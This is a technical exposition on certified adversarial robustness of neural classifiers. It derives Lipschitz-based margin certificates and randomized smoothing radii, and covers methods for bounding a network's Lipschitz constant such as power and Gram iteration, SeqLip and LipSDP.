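At a distance of exactly $R$, the two scores may tie. The theorems of Hein and Andriushchenko and of Brau and colleagues cover perturbations of this size, which is correct only if the classifier breaks ties in favour of its original prediction.

Take three linear scores of a two-dimensional input:

$$F_1 = 2x_1, \qquad F_2 = x_2, \qquad F_3 = -x_1 - x_2.$$

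At $x = (1, 0.5)$ the scores are 2, 0.5 and $-1.5$, so the classifier predicts class 1 with a margin of 1.5. The difference $F_1 - F_2$ has gradient $(2,-1)$, whose Euclidean length is $\sqrt5 \approx 2.236$, so a perturbation must have length at least $1.5/2.236 = 0.671$ to make the scores of classes 1 and 2 equal. The difference $F_1 - F_3$ has gradient $(3,1)$, of length 3.162, so the minimum length for class 3 is $3.5/3.162 = 1.107$. The certified radius is the smaller of the two, 0.671.

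No larger radius would be correct, because the point $(0.4, 0.8)$ is at distance 0.671 from $x$ and classes 1 and 2 both score 0.8 there. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that this pairwise bound is exact for every linear classifier, in any $p$-norm.

The minimum has to be taken over all other classes, because the class with the second highest score does not always have the nearest boundary. At $x = (1, -0.4)$, the same classifier gives scores of 2, $-0.4$ and $-0.6$. Class 2 has the second highest score and gives a radius of $2.4/2.236 = 1.07$. Class 3 has a slightly lower score, but the gap between its score and that of class 1 can shrink faster, reaching zero at a distance of $2.6/3.162 = 0.82$.

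### Local constants

For nonlinear scores, Hein and Andriushchenko use local constants. They measure the gradient of each difference only within a distance $r$ of the input. Let $L_j(r)$ be the largest dual norm that the gradient of $F_c - F_j$ reaches in that neighbourhood. Each choice of $r$ certifies the radius

$$R(r) = \min\left(r,\; \min_{j \ne c} \frac{\text{lead of } c \text{ over } j}{L_j(r)}\right),$$

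and the final certificate is the largest $R(r)$ over all $r > 0$. The outer minimum keeps the certificate from reaching beyond the neighbourhood in which the gradient bound holds. Enlarging $r$ relaxes that limit but can only raise the largest gradient, which lowers the fraction. The best $r$ lies where the two cross, and Hein and Andriushchenko find it by binary search.

Suppose the score difference between two classes is $g(x) = x^2 - 1$ and the input is $x = 2$. Then $g(2) = 3$, and the nearest decision boundary is at $x = 1$, a distance of 1 away. Since $g$ has no Lipschitz constant on the whole line, no global Lipschitz bound can certify a radius. Within a distance $r$ of the input, however, the slope is at most $4 + 2r$ in absolute value, which gives a local Lipschitz constant.

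| $r$ | Largest slope | Lead divided by slope | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 0.714 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.581 | 5.162 | 0.581 | 0.581 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The largest radius that can be certified with a single slope bound for the whole neighbourhood is 0.581. This calculation assumes the steepest slope along the entire path, although the score cannot fall that fast near the start. Integrating the slope bound $4 + 2t$ over the distance $t$ travelled, from 0 to $r$, bounds the total fall by $4r + r^2$. This bound reaches 3 at $r = 0.646$, so the certified radius can be increased slightly to 0.646.

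Without the comparison with $r$, the certified radius can be wrong. The earlier two-class score that is flat except between $-0.01$ and $0.01$ has a local constant of zero at $x = 0.5$ for every $r$ up to 0.49, so the fraction alone would certify an infinite radius. With the comparison, the certified radius is 0.49, slightly less than the true distance of 0.5.

For images whose pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, the neighbourhood can exclude points with values outside that range, which may lower the largest gradient norm. The certificate then covers only perturbations that produce a valid image.

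The benefit of the local version depends on how tightly one can bound the gradient within the neighbourhood. For networks with one hidden layer, Hein and Andriushchenko obtained local constants up to 8 times smaller than the global bounds that Szegedy and colleagues suggested. Their results were worse for kernel classifiers, whose scores are weighted sums of similarities to the training images. On handwritten digits, one such classifier with standard regularisation had an average guaranteed radius of 0.058, while their attack needed perturbations averaging 1.91. Hein and Andriushchenko attribute most of this gap to their gradient bound, which bounds a large sum term by term and so ignores cancellation.

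### One constant for the whole score vector

Often the only constant available is a joint one, which bounds the change in all the scores together. Suppose $F$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ with the $p$-norm on both inputs and scores. The change in $F_c - F_j$ is the dot product of the change in $F$ with a vector that has $1$ in position $c$, $-1$ in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. By Hölder's inequality, it is at most the $q$-norm of that vector times the $p$-norm of the change in $F$. The $q$-norm is $(1 + 1)^{1/q} = 2^{(p-1)/p}$, so every difference has a constant of at most $2^{(p-1)/p}L$. Dividing the margin by this gives

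$$R = \frac{\text{margin}}{2^{(p-1)/p}\,L}.$$

The factor is 1 for the 1-norm, $\sqrt2$ for the Euclidean norm and 2 for the maximum norm.

Li, Haque and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, prove the same result by finding the smallest change in the score vector that lets a rival class catch up with the top one. To close a gap of $a$, the fall in the top score and the rise in the rival's score must add up to $a$. For $p > 1$, the smallest such change moves each score by $a/2$ and leaves the others alone. Its $p$-norm is $a / 2^{(p-1)/p}$, which the Lipschitz condition limits to $L\|\delta\|$. With the Euclidean norm and a gap of 1, moving one score by the full gap is a change of size 1, while splitting the move between the two scores is a change of about 0.707.

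Papers write the factor differently. In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) multiply the margin by $2^{1/p}/2$ and divide by $L$, while Brau and colleagues divide the margin by $2^{1/q}L$. All three formulas agree. The $p$ in the factor refers to the norm on the scores. If the Lipschitz constant is defined with the maximum norm on inputs and the Euclidean norm on scores, the factor is $\sqrt2$ and the radius is a distance in the maximum norm.

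No smaller factor is valid for every classifier with a given margin and $L$. For example, for a real input $x$, the scores $F_1 = Lx/2^{1/p}$ and $F_2 = -F_1$ have joint constant $L$, and the formula gives the exact distance to their boundary at $x = 0$. For other classifiers, the formula can give a radius far smaller than the true distance, because the input direction that changes the score vector most may not be the one that closes the gap between the scores.

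A third kind of constant bounds each score separately. Since $\|\nabla F_c - \nabla F_j\|$ is at most $\|\nabla F_c\| + \|\nabla F_j\|$, one can divide each lead by the sum of the two constants, or more crudely divide the margin by twice the largest constant of any class. For the three-class example at $x = (1, 0.5)$, the four versions give these radii:

| Divisor | 1-norm | Euclidean norm | Maximum norm |
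|---|---|---|---|
| Constant of each difference | 0.75 | 0.671 | 0.5 |
| Sum of the two classes' constants | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Joint constant times $2^{(p-1)/p}$ | 0.5 | 0.461 | 0.375 |
| Twice the largest single-class constant | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The top row is the true distance. In the Euclidean column, the joint constant is 2.303, the spectral norm of the matrix with rows $(2,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, which gives a guaranteed radius of $1.5/(\sqrt2 \times 2.303) = 0.461$. The largest single-class constant is 2, the length of $(2,0)$, which gives a radius of $1.5/(2 \times 2) = 0.375$.

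Only the top row is certain to keep its place in this order. For example, if ten scores all had the same gradient of length 1, their joint constant would be $\sqrt{10}$ and the joint divisor would be about 4.5, while twice the largest single-class constant would be 2. The true constant of the difference between any two scores would be zero.

If a network's last layer is linear, we can get most of the benefit of the pairwise version with little extra computation. Let $K$ be a Euclidean Lipschitz constant for the layers before the last, taken together, and let $w_c$ and $w_j$ be the last layer's weight vectors for classes $c$ and $j$. The difference between the two classes' scores then has a Lipschitz constant of at most $K\|w_c - w_j\|_2$. Once $K$ is known, each pair requires only a vector subtraction and a norm.

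The most common mistake with these formulas is to divide the margin by a joint Euclidean constant and forget the factor of $\sqrt2$. The resulting radius is 41% larger than the proof supports. In the three-class example it would be 0.651, which is still below the true distance of 0.671, so an attack would not reveal the mistake. For the two opposite scores above, an attack would succeed inside the claimed radius.

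### Rescaling the scores

Multiplying every score by the same positive number scales the margin and all the constants by that number, so their ratio stays the same. Multiplying the example's scores by 10 gives a margin of 15 and a joint constant of 23.03, and the radius is still 0.461. Readers therefore can't infer anything about robustness from the margin or the constant alone.

In the CIFAR-10 example from Brau and colleagues, the ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, so softmax gives the predicted class about 27,000 times the probability of the runner-up. Yet a perturbation of about 0.07, less than a third of the radius that the 1-Lipschitz network guaranteed, is enough to reduce the margin to zero. Dividing all the ResNet's scores by 146 would make its margin fall by an average of 1 per unit of distance along that perturbation, but it would also shrink the margin to 0.07 and leave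 the decision boundary where it was.

A term shared by all the scores, by contrast, affects the joint certificate but not the pairwise one. Adding $100x_1$ to all three scores in the example raises the joint constant from 2.3 to about 174 and cuts the joint certificate from 0.461 to 0.006, while the pairwise certificate stays at 0.671. (The training penalty that Hein and Andriushchenko propose acts on differences of gradients, and so ignores such terms as well.)

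When a joint Euclidean constant has to be used, this suggests subtracting the average score from each score before bounding the constant. The subtraction is an orthogonal projection of the score vector, so it can never increase the constant. In the example, it lowers the constant from 2.303 to 2.236 and raises the radius from 0.461 to 0.474. With $100x_1$ added, it completely removes the effect of that term on the constant and the radius.

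### When the certificate equals the true distance

For two classes, suppose $g = F_1 - F_2$ has Euclidean Lipschitz constant 1, so the certified radius at $x$ is $|g(x)|$. This radius equals the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary only if $g$ changes at rate 1 along the entire shortest path to the boundary; otherwise, it is smaller.

The signed distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, is a score with no such shortfall. Its gradient has length 1 wherever it is differentiable. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues prove a partial converse in *Robust-by-Design Classification via Unitary-Gradient Neural Networks*: if a score $g$ is smooth and its gradient has length 1 on an open set containing the boundary, then $g$ equals the signed distance in some neighbourhood of the boundary. They call a model whose score equals the signed distance a signed distance classifier.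 Such a model also gives the nearest point on the boundary, $x - g(x)\nabla g(x)$.

A simple nonlinear example is $g(x) = \|x\|_2 - 1$, whose boundary in two dimensions is the unit circle. At a point 0.3 from the centre, $g$ is $-0.7$ and the circle is 0.7 away. The gradient has length 1 everywhere except at the centre, where it does not exist. Some such exception is unavoidable, because the only smooth functions with a gradient of length 1 on the entire space are linear functions plus a constant.

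For networks with kinks, a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere does not guarantee that the certificate is exact far from the boundary. For example, a score on the real line could equal 1 at $x = 0$, fall to 0.5 at $x = 0.5$, rise back to 1 at $x = 1$ and then fall to 0 at $x = 2$, while to the left of 0 it keeps rising as $x$ decreases. Its slope is 1 or $-1$ everywhere except at the kinks. At $x = 0$ the certified radius is 1, but the boundary is 2 away.

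In a signed distance classifier with more than two classes, every difference $F_i - F_j$ must be the signed distance to the boundary between classes $i$ and $j$, so the margin is the distance itself, with no factor of $\sqrt2$. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues built networks in which every difference has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, and compared their certificates on CIFAR-10 with the smallest perturbations that an optimiser could find. With normalised inputs, the certificates averaged 96% of those perturbations, compared with 26%, 44% and 52% for three other 1-Lipschitz networks. An optimiser can miss the smallest perturbation, so the true percentages may be higher.

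On raw images the figure for the new networks fell to about 70%, against 34% to 58% for the others, partly because the comparison allowed only perturbations that kept every pixel between 0 and 1. The nearest point on the decision boundary may lie outside that range, and then the nearest valid image on the boundary is farther away than any radius the certificate could guarantee. The tighter certificates also came with lower accuracy. On normalised images of the standard size, the new networks classified at most 72.7% correctly, compared with 78% to 79% for the original versions of the other three.

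### Randomized smoothing

All the certificates so far need a bound on the network's own Lipschitz constant. Randomized smoothing avoids this by replacing the network with a smoothed classifier, which can be built from any base classifier. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate of the input and predicts the class that the base classifier is most likely to return. Its score for class $i$ is the probability $p_i(x)$ that the base classifier returns $i$ on the noisy input. Averaging over the noise makes these scores Lipschitz, however irregular the base classifier is.

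Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the prediction stays the same within a Euclidean distance of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the top two classes. $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is at most $a$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. Their proof uses a result from hypothesis testing, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, derived the same radius as a Lipschitz certificate.

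The derivation starts from the slope of one probability $p_i$ in a direction $u$ of length 1. Let $h$ be 1 where the base classifier returns class $i$ and 0 elsewhere, and let $X$ be a vector of independent standard Gaussian variables. Then

$$u \cdot \nabla p_i(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(x + \sigma X)\,(X \cdot u)\big].$$

Moving the input in the direction $u$ gives more weight to noisy inputs on that side and less to those on the other side, and the factor $X \cdot u$ represents this change in weight.

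The expectation is largest, at $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.40$, when $h$ is 1 where $X \cdot u$ is positive and 0 elsewhere. So every $p_i$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $0.40/\sigma$, and dividing $p_A - p_B$ by twice this constant certifies a radius of $1.25\,\sigma\,(p_A - p_B)$. (Salman and colleagues give a constant twice as large, because their proof uses only that $h$ lies between $-1$ and 1.) This radius cannot exceed $1.25\sigma$, even when the base classifier returns the same class for every noisy input.

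The bound is loose because a probability near 0 or 1 cannot change as fast as one near 1/2. Suppose $p_i(x) = p$. Among all functions $h$ with this average, $p_i$ has the steepest slope along $u$ when $h$ is 1 on the half-space $X \cdot u \ge -\Phi^{-1}(p)$ and 0 elsewhere, because this puts all the weight where $X \cdot u$ is largest. The slope is then $\phi(\Phi^{-1}(p))/\sigma$, where $\phi$ is the Gaussian density. This is $0.40/\sigma$ at $p = 1/2$ but $0.027/\sigma$ at $p = 0.99$.

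The transformed probabilities $G_i = \Phi^{-1}(p_i)$ keep the order of the classes because $\Phi^{-1}$ is increasing. The derivative of $\Phi^{-1}$ at $p$ is $1/\phi(\Phi^{-1}(p))$, which cancels the density in the slope bound and leaves $1/\sigma$. Each $G_i$ therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$ for any base classifier, and the difference between any two has a constant of at most $2/\sigma$. Dividing $G_A - G_B$ by $2/\sigma$ gives Cohen and colleagues' radius.

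For example, with $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.05$, the transformed scores are 1.28 and $-1.64$, and the certified radius is 0.73. With the untransformed probabilities, the radius would be only 0.53. The advantage grows with confidence. For $p_A = 0.999$ and $p_B = 0.001$, the two radii are 1.55 and 0.63.

This derivation uses the crude bound of twice the largest single-class constant, but Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone. Some base classifier with those probabilities has a smoothed prediction that changes just beyond $R$. With two classes, the worst case is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the perturbation. Smoothing a linear classifier leaves its predictions unchanged, and $R$ then equals the input's exact distance to the boundary.

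The formula assumes the worst-case classifier, so the smoothed version of a real network may be more robust than the formula shows. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) replace the hard labels with the network's class probabilities and assume a Lipschitz constant for those. This excludes the half-space classifier, whose output jumps at the boundary and gives $G_i$ its steepest slope, and so lowers the Lipschitz constant of $G_i$. The gain is largest when the smoothed classifier is unsure. In their experiments, however, they estimated the constants from gradients at single inputs. These estimates can be too low, and they present the resulting accuracies as approximations, not guarantees.

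Their formula for several classes can overstate the guaranteed radius even with correct constants. It gives a radius of $\frac12(G_A/L_A - G_B/L_B)$, where $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the Lipschitz constants of the two transformed scores, but those constants guarantee only $(G_A - G_B)/(L_A + L_B)$. The two radii are equal if $L_A = L_B$. With $G_A = 1$, $G_B = -1$, $L_A = 1$ and $L_B = 0.5$, the formula gives 1.5, although the constants allow the scores to tie at a distance of 1.33.

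### Why smoothing certificates are probabilistic

Given the true class probabilities, the randomized smoothing theorem guarantees the radius with certainty. Those probabilities can't be computed exactly when the base classifier is a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling. Their program first runs the network on 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class. It then runs the network on 100,000 fresh copies and computes a lower bound on $p_A$ that holds with 99.9% confidence. Using this bound in place of $p_A$, it takes $1 - p_A$ as the upper bound on $p_B$, which simplifies the radius to $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The program abstains if the lower bound is not above 1/2.

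Each run therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of returning a false radius. Over 10,000 test images, this means up to ten false certificates on average.

Sampling also limits the size of the radius. If all $n$ noisy copies receive the same label, the lower bound on $p_A$ at 99.9% confidence is $0.001^{1/n}$. For $n = 100{,}000$ this bound is 0.99993, so the radius is at most $3.8\sigma$, even if the base classifier always returns the same class. Certifying $4\sigma$ takes about 220,000 samples, and $5\sigma$ takes about 24 million. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph on their graphics card.

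More noise gives larger radii for the same probabilities, but makes the images harder to classify. With $\sigma = 0.25$, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier had 67% ordinary accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, meaning that 49% of the images had a correct prediction with a certified radius of at least 0.5. With $\sigma = 1$, ordinary accuracy was 44%, and certified accuracy at radius 3 was 12%.

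Estimating $p_B$ separately, instead of using $1 - p_A$, can certify inputs at which no class has a majority. For $p_A = 0.45$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is $0.58\sigma$, while the simplified formula certifies no radius. But this requires bounding the probabilities of all classes at once, because the runner-up isn't known in advance. Delattre and colleagues show that some earlier work wrongly divided the permitted error between only two classes. Dividing it among all the classes is valid but makes the bounds looser than necessary when there are 1,000 classes. Their method groups the unlikely classes together, which usually leaves three to five groups to bound.

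The certificate applies to the ideal smoothed classifier, but a deployed system has to estimate that classifier's prediction from samples. Cohen and colleagues' prediction program abstains when the top class's lead among the samples is too small. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius cannot change the ideal prediction, but may be able to push the top class's probability down to just over 1/2 and so make the program abstain most of the time.

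## Bounding the constant of a trained network

Every certificate in the previous section except randomized smoothing needs an upper bound on a Lipschitz constant. For a trained network, the fastest bound to compute requires only a few matrix norms, while computing the exact constant can take impractically long. More computation usually gives a smaller bound and so a larger certified radius. But some common procedures can return a number below the true constant, and a radius calculated from that number is not guaranteed to be safe.

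### Multiplying the layers' constants

A network applies its layers one after another. If layer $k$ has Lipschitz constant $L_k$, two inputs at distance 1 are at most $L_1$ apart after the first layer, at most $L_2 L_1$ apart after the second, and so on. A network with $K$ layers therefore satisfies

$$L \le L_1 L_2 \cdots L_K.$$

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, or of upper bounds on them, is an upper bound on the network's constant if we use the same norm for each layer's output and the next layer's input. A linear layer's constant is the operator norm of its weight matrix, because the bias cancels when we subtract two outputs. ReLU has constant 1, so the Euclidean bound for a ReLU network is the product of its weight matrices' spectral norms. For the maximum norm, the factors are the matrices' largest absolute row sums, which are easy to compute.

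Luo and colleagues prove similar rules for networks that are not simple chains. If a network adds the outputs of two branches, the constant of the result is at most the sum of theirs, so a residual block $x + g(x)$ has a constant of at most 1 plus that of $g$. If it joins the two outputs into one vector, the square of the resulting Euclidean constant is at most the sum of the squares of theirs. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, turn the same idea into an algorithm, AutoLip, which bounds each operation in a program using the bounds for the operations before it. These rules do not account for cancellation, so for $g(x) - g(x)$, which is always zero, the addition rule gives a bound of twice the constant of $g$.

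Szegedy and colleagues computed the layer bounds for AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. The bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for its five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for its three dense layers. None exceeds 11, but their product is about 793,000. With that as the joint constant, a margin of 10 certifies a Euclidean radius of about 0.000009. Changing one pixel by a single level, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 with 256 levels, is a perturbation over 400 times larger than that radius.

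Even the figure of 793,000 leaves out AlexNet's pooling and normalisation layers. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window, can increase distances if the windows overlap, although Szegedy and colleagues state that it never does. AlexNet's windows are three pixels wide and start two pixels apart, so one pixel can be the largest in four windows at once. Raising that pixel by 1 then raises four outputs by 1, which is a Euclidean distance of 2. Each of AlexNet's three max-pooling layers therefore has a constant of 2.

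### Why the product is too large

The block $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Its weight matrices are the column $(1,-1)$ and the row $(1,-1)$, each with spectral norm $\sqrt2$, so the product bound is 2. A chain of ten blocks still computes $x$, but its product bound is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. The bound is loose because it allows both ReLUs in a block to be active at once, when only one is active for any nonzero $x$.

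The product can also be too large because successive layers stretch different directions. Suppose a network's first layer multiplies $x_1$ by 3 and leaves $x_2$ unchanged, and its second layer, after a ReLU, leaves the first coordinate unchanged and multiplies the second by 3. Each layer has spectral norm 3, so the product bound is 9. But each coordinate is tripled only once, so the true constant is 3.

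Scaman and Virmaux estimate how much this misalignment could matter. They consider layers that strongly stretch one direction and hardly any other. The direction that one layer stretches most and the direction that the next layer is most sensitive to are chosen at random. The ReLUs between the layers align these two vectors best when they pass the coordinates where the vectors have the same sign and block the rest. In high dimension, the remaining dot product tends to $1/\pi$. A network with five linear layers has four sets of ReLUs, so the product bound would be about $\pi^4 \approx 97$ times too large. In a trained network, the directions are not independent and the other singular values are not negligible, so Scaman and Virmaux treat this factor as the most that alignment alone could improve the bound.

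*Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) gives a sharper result for untrained networks whose weights are drawn from a standard random initialisation. If such a network is wide enough and has no biases, its Lipschitz constant grows with the number of hidden layers $H$ only like $\sqrt{\ln(eH)}$, up to a fixed factor. The product bound grows much faster, because a large square weight matrix drawn this way has a spectral norm of about 2.83. Going from 10 to 20 hidden layers multiplies the product bound by about 33,000, while $\sqrt{\ln(eH)}$ rises by about 10%. The product bound is therefore too loose to be useful for deep networks even before training. Training changes the weights, so these figures should not be applied to trained networks.

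Balancing a ReLU network's weights before multiplying their norms is an easy way to remove one source of looseness in the product bound. Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026), in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, point out that multiplying a ReLU's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number doesn't change the network's output. It can change the product bound, though. For $0.1\,\text{ReLU}(10x_1) + 10\,\text{ReLU}(0.1x_2)$, the bound is about 100. Rewriting the same function as $\text{ReLU}(x_1) + \text{ReLU}(x_2)$ lowers it to $\sqrt2$, which is the true constant.

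### Computing a layer's spectral norm

The usual way to compute the spectral norm of a weight matrix $W$ is power iteration:

1. Pick a random vector $v$ of length 1.
2. Compute $W^\top W v$.
3. Divide the result by its length to get a new $v$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then return $\|Wv\|_2$.

We can write $v$ as a combination of the right singular vectors of $W$, the perpendicular input directions that $W$ stretches by its singular values. Each round multiplies every component by the square of its singular value, so the component with the largest singular value eventually dominates. This takes many rounds when the top two singular values are close.

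The spectral norm is the largest value of $\|Wv\|_2$ over all vectors of length 1, so any particular unit vector $v$ gives a value that is at most the norm. Stopping the iteration early can therefore underestimate a layer's factor, and the product of such factors may not be an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. Start with $G = W$ and replace $G$ by $G^\top G$ a total of $k$ times. Each replacement squares all the singular values. The Frobenius norm $\|G\|_F$, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is also the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is at least the largest of them. Undoing the squaring gives

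$$\|W\|_2 \le \|G\|_F^{1/2^k}.$$

The matrix that doubles $x_1$ and leaves $x_2$ alone has norm 2. The two methods give these values for it, with power iteration starting from the direction $(1,1)$.

| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |
| 3 | 1.9998 | 2.000002 |

For a matrix of rank $r$, $k$ rounds of Gram iteration overestimate the norm by a factor of at most $r^{1/2^{k+1}}$. With $r = 4{,}096$ and ten rounds, the overestimate is at most 0.4%. Each round multiplies two matrices, which takes far more computation than multiplying a matrix by a vector. The entries of $G$ also grow so fast that the program has to rescale $G$ in every round and correct for the rescaling at the end.

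Stopping power iteration early can cause serious errors. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, trained CIFAR-10 networks to have small bounds, using power iteration from a random start at every update. Certified accuracy was 0.5% with two iterations per update and 51.6% with ten. They attribute the low accuracy to inaccurate singular values and overfitting. Starting instead from vectors saved in the previous pass over the data gave 54.3% with two iterations. When they computed norms for certification after training, one layer took 137 iterations on average to converge.

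A convolutional layer is also linear, but its matrix is usually too big to write down. A layer that maps 64 channels of 32 by 32 pixels to an output of the same size has a matrix with 4.3 billion entries, although its 3-by-3 filters contain only 36,864 weights. Scaman and Virmaux note that $W^\top W v$ is the gradient of $\frac12\|f(v) - f(0)\|_2^2$, where $f$ is the layer. Automatic differentiation can therefore carry out step 2 of power iteration by computing this gradient, without forming the matrix.

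Szegedy and colleagues used the Fourier transform instead, which separates a convolution into independent frequencies. At each frequency, a layer that moves its filters one pixel at a time acts as a small matrix with a row per output channel and a column per input channel. The layer's norm is the largest spectral norm of these matrices. (This is exact if the convolution wraps around the edges of the image. With zeros beyond the edges, the maximum over all frequencies is still an upper bound.)

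The norm of a small matrix made from the filter weights can underestimate the layer's norm. For example, a filter that adds each number in a sequence to the next has weights $(1,1)$, which have length $\sqrt2$. But the filter doubles every entry of a long constant sequence, so the layer's norm is 2.

### Dropping units that stay inactive

Near a particular input, many ReLUs always output 0, and Huang and colleagues use this to tighten the product bound. They compute, layer by layer, the range of values each ReLU's input can take for all network inputs within the chosen radius. If the whole range is zero or below, the ReLU outputs 0 throughout the neighbourhood, so they delete its row from the weight matrix before it and its column from the matrix after it. They then multiply the spectral norms of the reduced matrices. Deleting rows or columns can't increase a spectral norm, so the local bound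 never exceeds the global product.

In the chain of ten blocks, if the input is $0.5$ and the radius is $0.3$, the second ReLU in the first block receives a number between $-0.8$ and $-0.2$. We can therefore delete it, which reduces both norms from $\sqrt2$ to 1. The same happens in every later block, so the local bound is 1 instead of 1,024. But if the neighbourhood contains zero, neither ReLU stays inactive throughout, and the bound is 1,024 again.

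The gain can be small for a network trained without this method. Huang and colleagues applied their bound to an existing CIFAR-10 network and raised its certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, about 0.14, from 51.3% to 51.8%. Training the same architecture with the local bound gave 54.3%. Their best result, 60.7%, came from a network that replaced ReLU with an activation that returns the larger and the smaller of two inputs. This was a record in 2021, but networks with built-in Lipschitz constants have since passed it.

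The method must compute new norms for every input. Huang and colleagues saved time by first setting aside the test images that the global bound already certified (51.0%) and those that the network misclassified originally or under attack (35.2%). Only the remaining 13.8% needed a local bound. Because they computed the norms by power iteration, their certificates hold only up to its error. Gram iteration on the reduced matrices would remove this limitation.

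### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

A network with one hidden layer of $n$ ReLUs and a single output has gradient $W_1^\top D w_2$, where $W_1$ holds the first layer's weights, $w_2$ holds the output weights, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with 1 for each active unit and 0 for each inactive one. If every combination of active units can occur, the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest of the $2^n$ possible gradients. The squared length is a quadratic function of the diagonal entries of $D$, and maximising such a function over zeros and ones is a classic hard problem.

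Scaman and Virmaux use a problem of this kind to prove that deciding whether a two-layer ReLU network's Lipschitz constant is at most a given number is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute the exact constant of every network in polynomial time. The theorem concerns only exact answers in the worst case, so it does not rule out good upper bounds or exact answers on small networks.

SeqLip, their improvement on the product bound, takes two neighbouring linear layers at a time and searches for the combination of active units between them that gives the largest norm. An exhaustive search gives a true upper bound but is feasible only for layers of up to about 20 units. For wider layers, they use gradient ascent, which can stop short of the maximum and return a value that is too low. The error was at most 1% wherever they could compute the correct answer, but this does not guarantee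 similar accuracy on larger networks.

### LipSDP

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced LipSDP, which avoids the search over combinations altogether. It relies on a fact about the slope of the activation function. The slope of ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so if the input to a unit changes by $\Delta v$, its output changes by some $\Delta z$ between 0 and $\Delta v$. It follows that

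$$\Delta z\,(\Delta v - \Delta z) \ge 0.$$

The same inequality holds for the sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent and many other activation functions.

Take a network with one hidden layer and weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$. When the input changes by $\Delta x$, the hidden units' inputs change by $\Delta v = W_1\Delta x$ and the scores change by $W_2\Delta z$. Now choose a multiplier $\lambda_j \ge 0$ for each hidden unit, and suppose that

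$$\rho\,\|\Delta x\|_2^2 - \|W_2 \Delta z\|_2^2 \;\ge\; 2\sum_j \lambda_j\, \Delta z_j (\Delta v_j - \Delta z_j)$$

for all vectors $\Delta x$ and $\Delta z$. For any change that the network can actually produce, the right-hand side is zero or positive. The left-hand side must be too, so $\sqrt\rho$ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

Everything in this condition is quadratic in $\Delta x$ and $\Delta z$, so we can write it as a matrix inequality:

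$$\begin{bmatrix} \rho I & -W_1^\top \Lambda \\ -\Lambda W_1 & 2\Lambda - W_2^\top W_2 \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0.$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the diagonal matrix of the multipliers, and $\succeq 0$ means that the matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Finding the smallest $\rho$ that satisfies such an inequality is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem for which solvers can find the global optimum. Any $\rho$ and $\Lambda$ that satisfy the inequality give a true upper bound, even if not optimal. Solvers work with rounded numbers, so checking the eigenvalues of the matrix they return is wise.

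LipSDP-Neuron gives every unit its own multiplier, while LipSDP-Layer uses one multiplier per layer, which makes it faster but its bound looser. For the network whose two layers triple different coordinates, LipSDP-Neuron returns the true constant, 3, while LipSDP-Layer returns 5 and the product bound is 9. LipSDP-Neuron's bound also stays the same when we shift scale between the weights before and after a ReLU, because its multipliers compensate.

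A third variant, LipSDP-Network, adds constraints on pairs of units, and the 2019 paper presents it as the most accurate. These constraints require the difference between two units' output changes to lie between zero and the difference between their input changes, which is not always true for ReLU. If one unit's input rises from 0 to 1 and another's from $-2$ to $-1$, the input changes are equal, so the output changes should be equal too, but they are 1 and 0. The variant's results are therefore not guaranteed to be upper bounds.

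The valid variants correct for misaligned layers but not for units that are never active together. For $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x)$ they still return 2. The slope inequality still holds if we replace every ReLU with the identity, so LipSDP cannot return less than the norm of the product of the weight matrices. For ten blocks that norm is 1,024, no better than the product bound.

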